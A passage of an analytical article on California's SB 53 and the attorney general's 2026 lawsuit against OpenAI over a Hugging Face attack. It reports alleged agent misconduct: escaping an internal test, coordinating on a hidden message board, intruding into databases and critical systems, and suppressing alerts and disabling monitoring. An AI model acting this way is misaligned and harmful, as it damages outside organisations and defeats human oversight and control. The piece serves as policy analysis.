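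Still, SB 53 and similar laws could make such lawsuits easier. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. A prosecutor can make that kind of claim only if a company has said something specific about its safety practices. Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks should produce more such statements, unless the frameworks are too vague to contradict.

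### What testers and investigators found

The infrastructure revealed more where somebody had the access to look for problems or the power to ask about them. By April, tests by AISI, a public laboratory, had shown that a frontier model could take over a small simulated company network by itself. This demonstrated the relevant ability three months before Hugging Face, though with another company's model. A test of ability can't show whether a developer's own test environment is secure, and nobody had given AISI the job of checking that.

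The evaluators inside OpenAI found out how the agents had organised themselves. Around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A standard incident report, with a date and a short description, would be unlikely to include these details. But the public knows them only because OpenAI invited the evaluators in.

California's attorney general announced a formal inquiry in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases with sensitive health information and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems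 at OpenAI. No court has tested these allegations.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 similar attacks. Losing control of an agent doesn't always mean that it broke into a company, and some of the 80 incidents may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. The 100 notified organisations suggest that many outsiders were affected, but one runaway agent can easily affect several organisations, so the number of organisations can't be compared directly with the number of incidents.

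Bonta got this far with the ordinary powers of a state prosecutor, which gives some support to the view that existing law can deal with AI. But by his account, existing law hasn't worked very well. He says in the complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with his office, and that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

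Other officials are asking questions after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general is seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the federal inquiry the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue agents. Some officials initially misunderstood what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but agents had escaped from an internal test.

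In November, about three months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first known questions about safety incidents. If these are formal requests under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer without first proving that the incident itself broke the law. On paper, that is a stronger position than Bonta's. It is too early to know whether the companies will tell Brussels more than they told California, and the public may not find out, because the answers go to the Commission.

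### What confidential reports may contain

SB 53 may have produced evidence that the public can't see. The table includes only incidents that somebody made public. California keeps incident reports out of public records, so a report that worked exactly as the Legislature intended would not appear in the table. For example, a developer might have reported a different incident in March, and officials might have helped it prevent a worse one in April, without anyone outside knowing.

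The public record also doesn't show whether OpenAI's summaries of internal risk were used to tell the state in the second quarter that models under test had reached the internet. If OpenAI did tell the state, the failure in July was partly the state's. If it didn't, either the duty was too narrow or OpenAI read it narrowly. These explanations would call for quite different reforms.

Even a total count of incident reports in California's first annual summary, due in 2027, would help show how well the reporting system works. A count of zero after a year with more than 80 losses of control at one company would be strong evidence that the definition is too narrow. A count of 30 would suggest that the system collects much more than its critics think. The state could publish the total every quarter without revealing a trade secret, though a breakdown by type of incident might identify a company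 because so few developers are covered.

Even the companies do not know everything. OpenAI was still reviewing its records month by month in the autumn. A company that kept poor records of its agents' actions may never know what they did.

### How severe the harm could become

Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered are no longer hypothetical. In 2024 eight California members of Congress used that word for the concerns behind SB 1047 when they asked Newsom to veto it. Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now serious and documented, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve. OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

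People who agree on this can still disagree about what the rules should be. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they don't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still wants regulation, but by the federal government.

The question now is how severe this kind of harm may become. The 2026 cases mostly involved intrusion and stolen data, which are far less severe than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Bonta's complaint cites two reasons to expect worse. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That would give an agent more time to do damage before anybody noticed. A month later OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

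Insurers often estimate rare large losses from the pattern of smaller ones, and 80 incidents are enough to show how this might work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 80 did at least $10,000 in damage, and that incidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage. A billion dollars is five tenfold steps up, so we would expect 80 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0008, incidents to do at least that much damage. If incidents became only four times rarer at each step, we would expect about 0.08, roughly a hundred times as many. At 80 incidents a year, the first rate gives one such disaster every 1,250 years on average, and the second gives one about every 13 years.

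Finding out which figure is closer requires a fairly complete record of the small incidents and the damage each one did. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that forecasts of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a reliable theory behind them. Such a record would supply some past cases for one kind of harm, but not the theory, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would look like a bigger version of the Hugging Face attack or like something else. The pattern would also shift with each new model, and nobody could learn anything about biological weapons from it.

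OpenAI presumably has much of this record for its own agents. Bonta says he has asked for it and received high-level descriptions of selected incidents.
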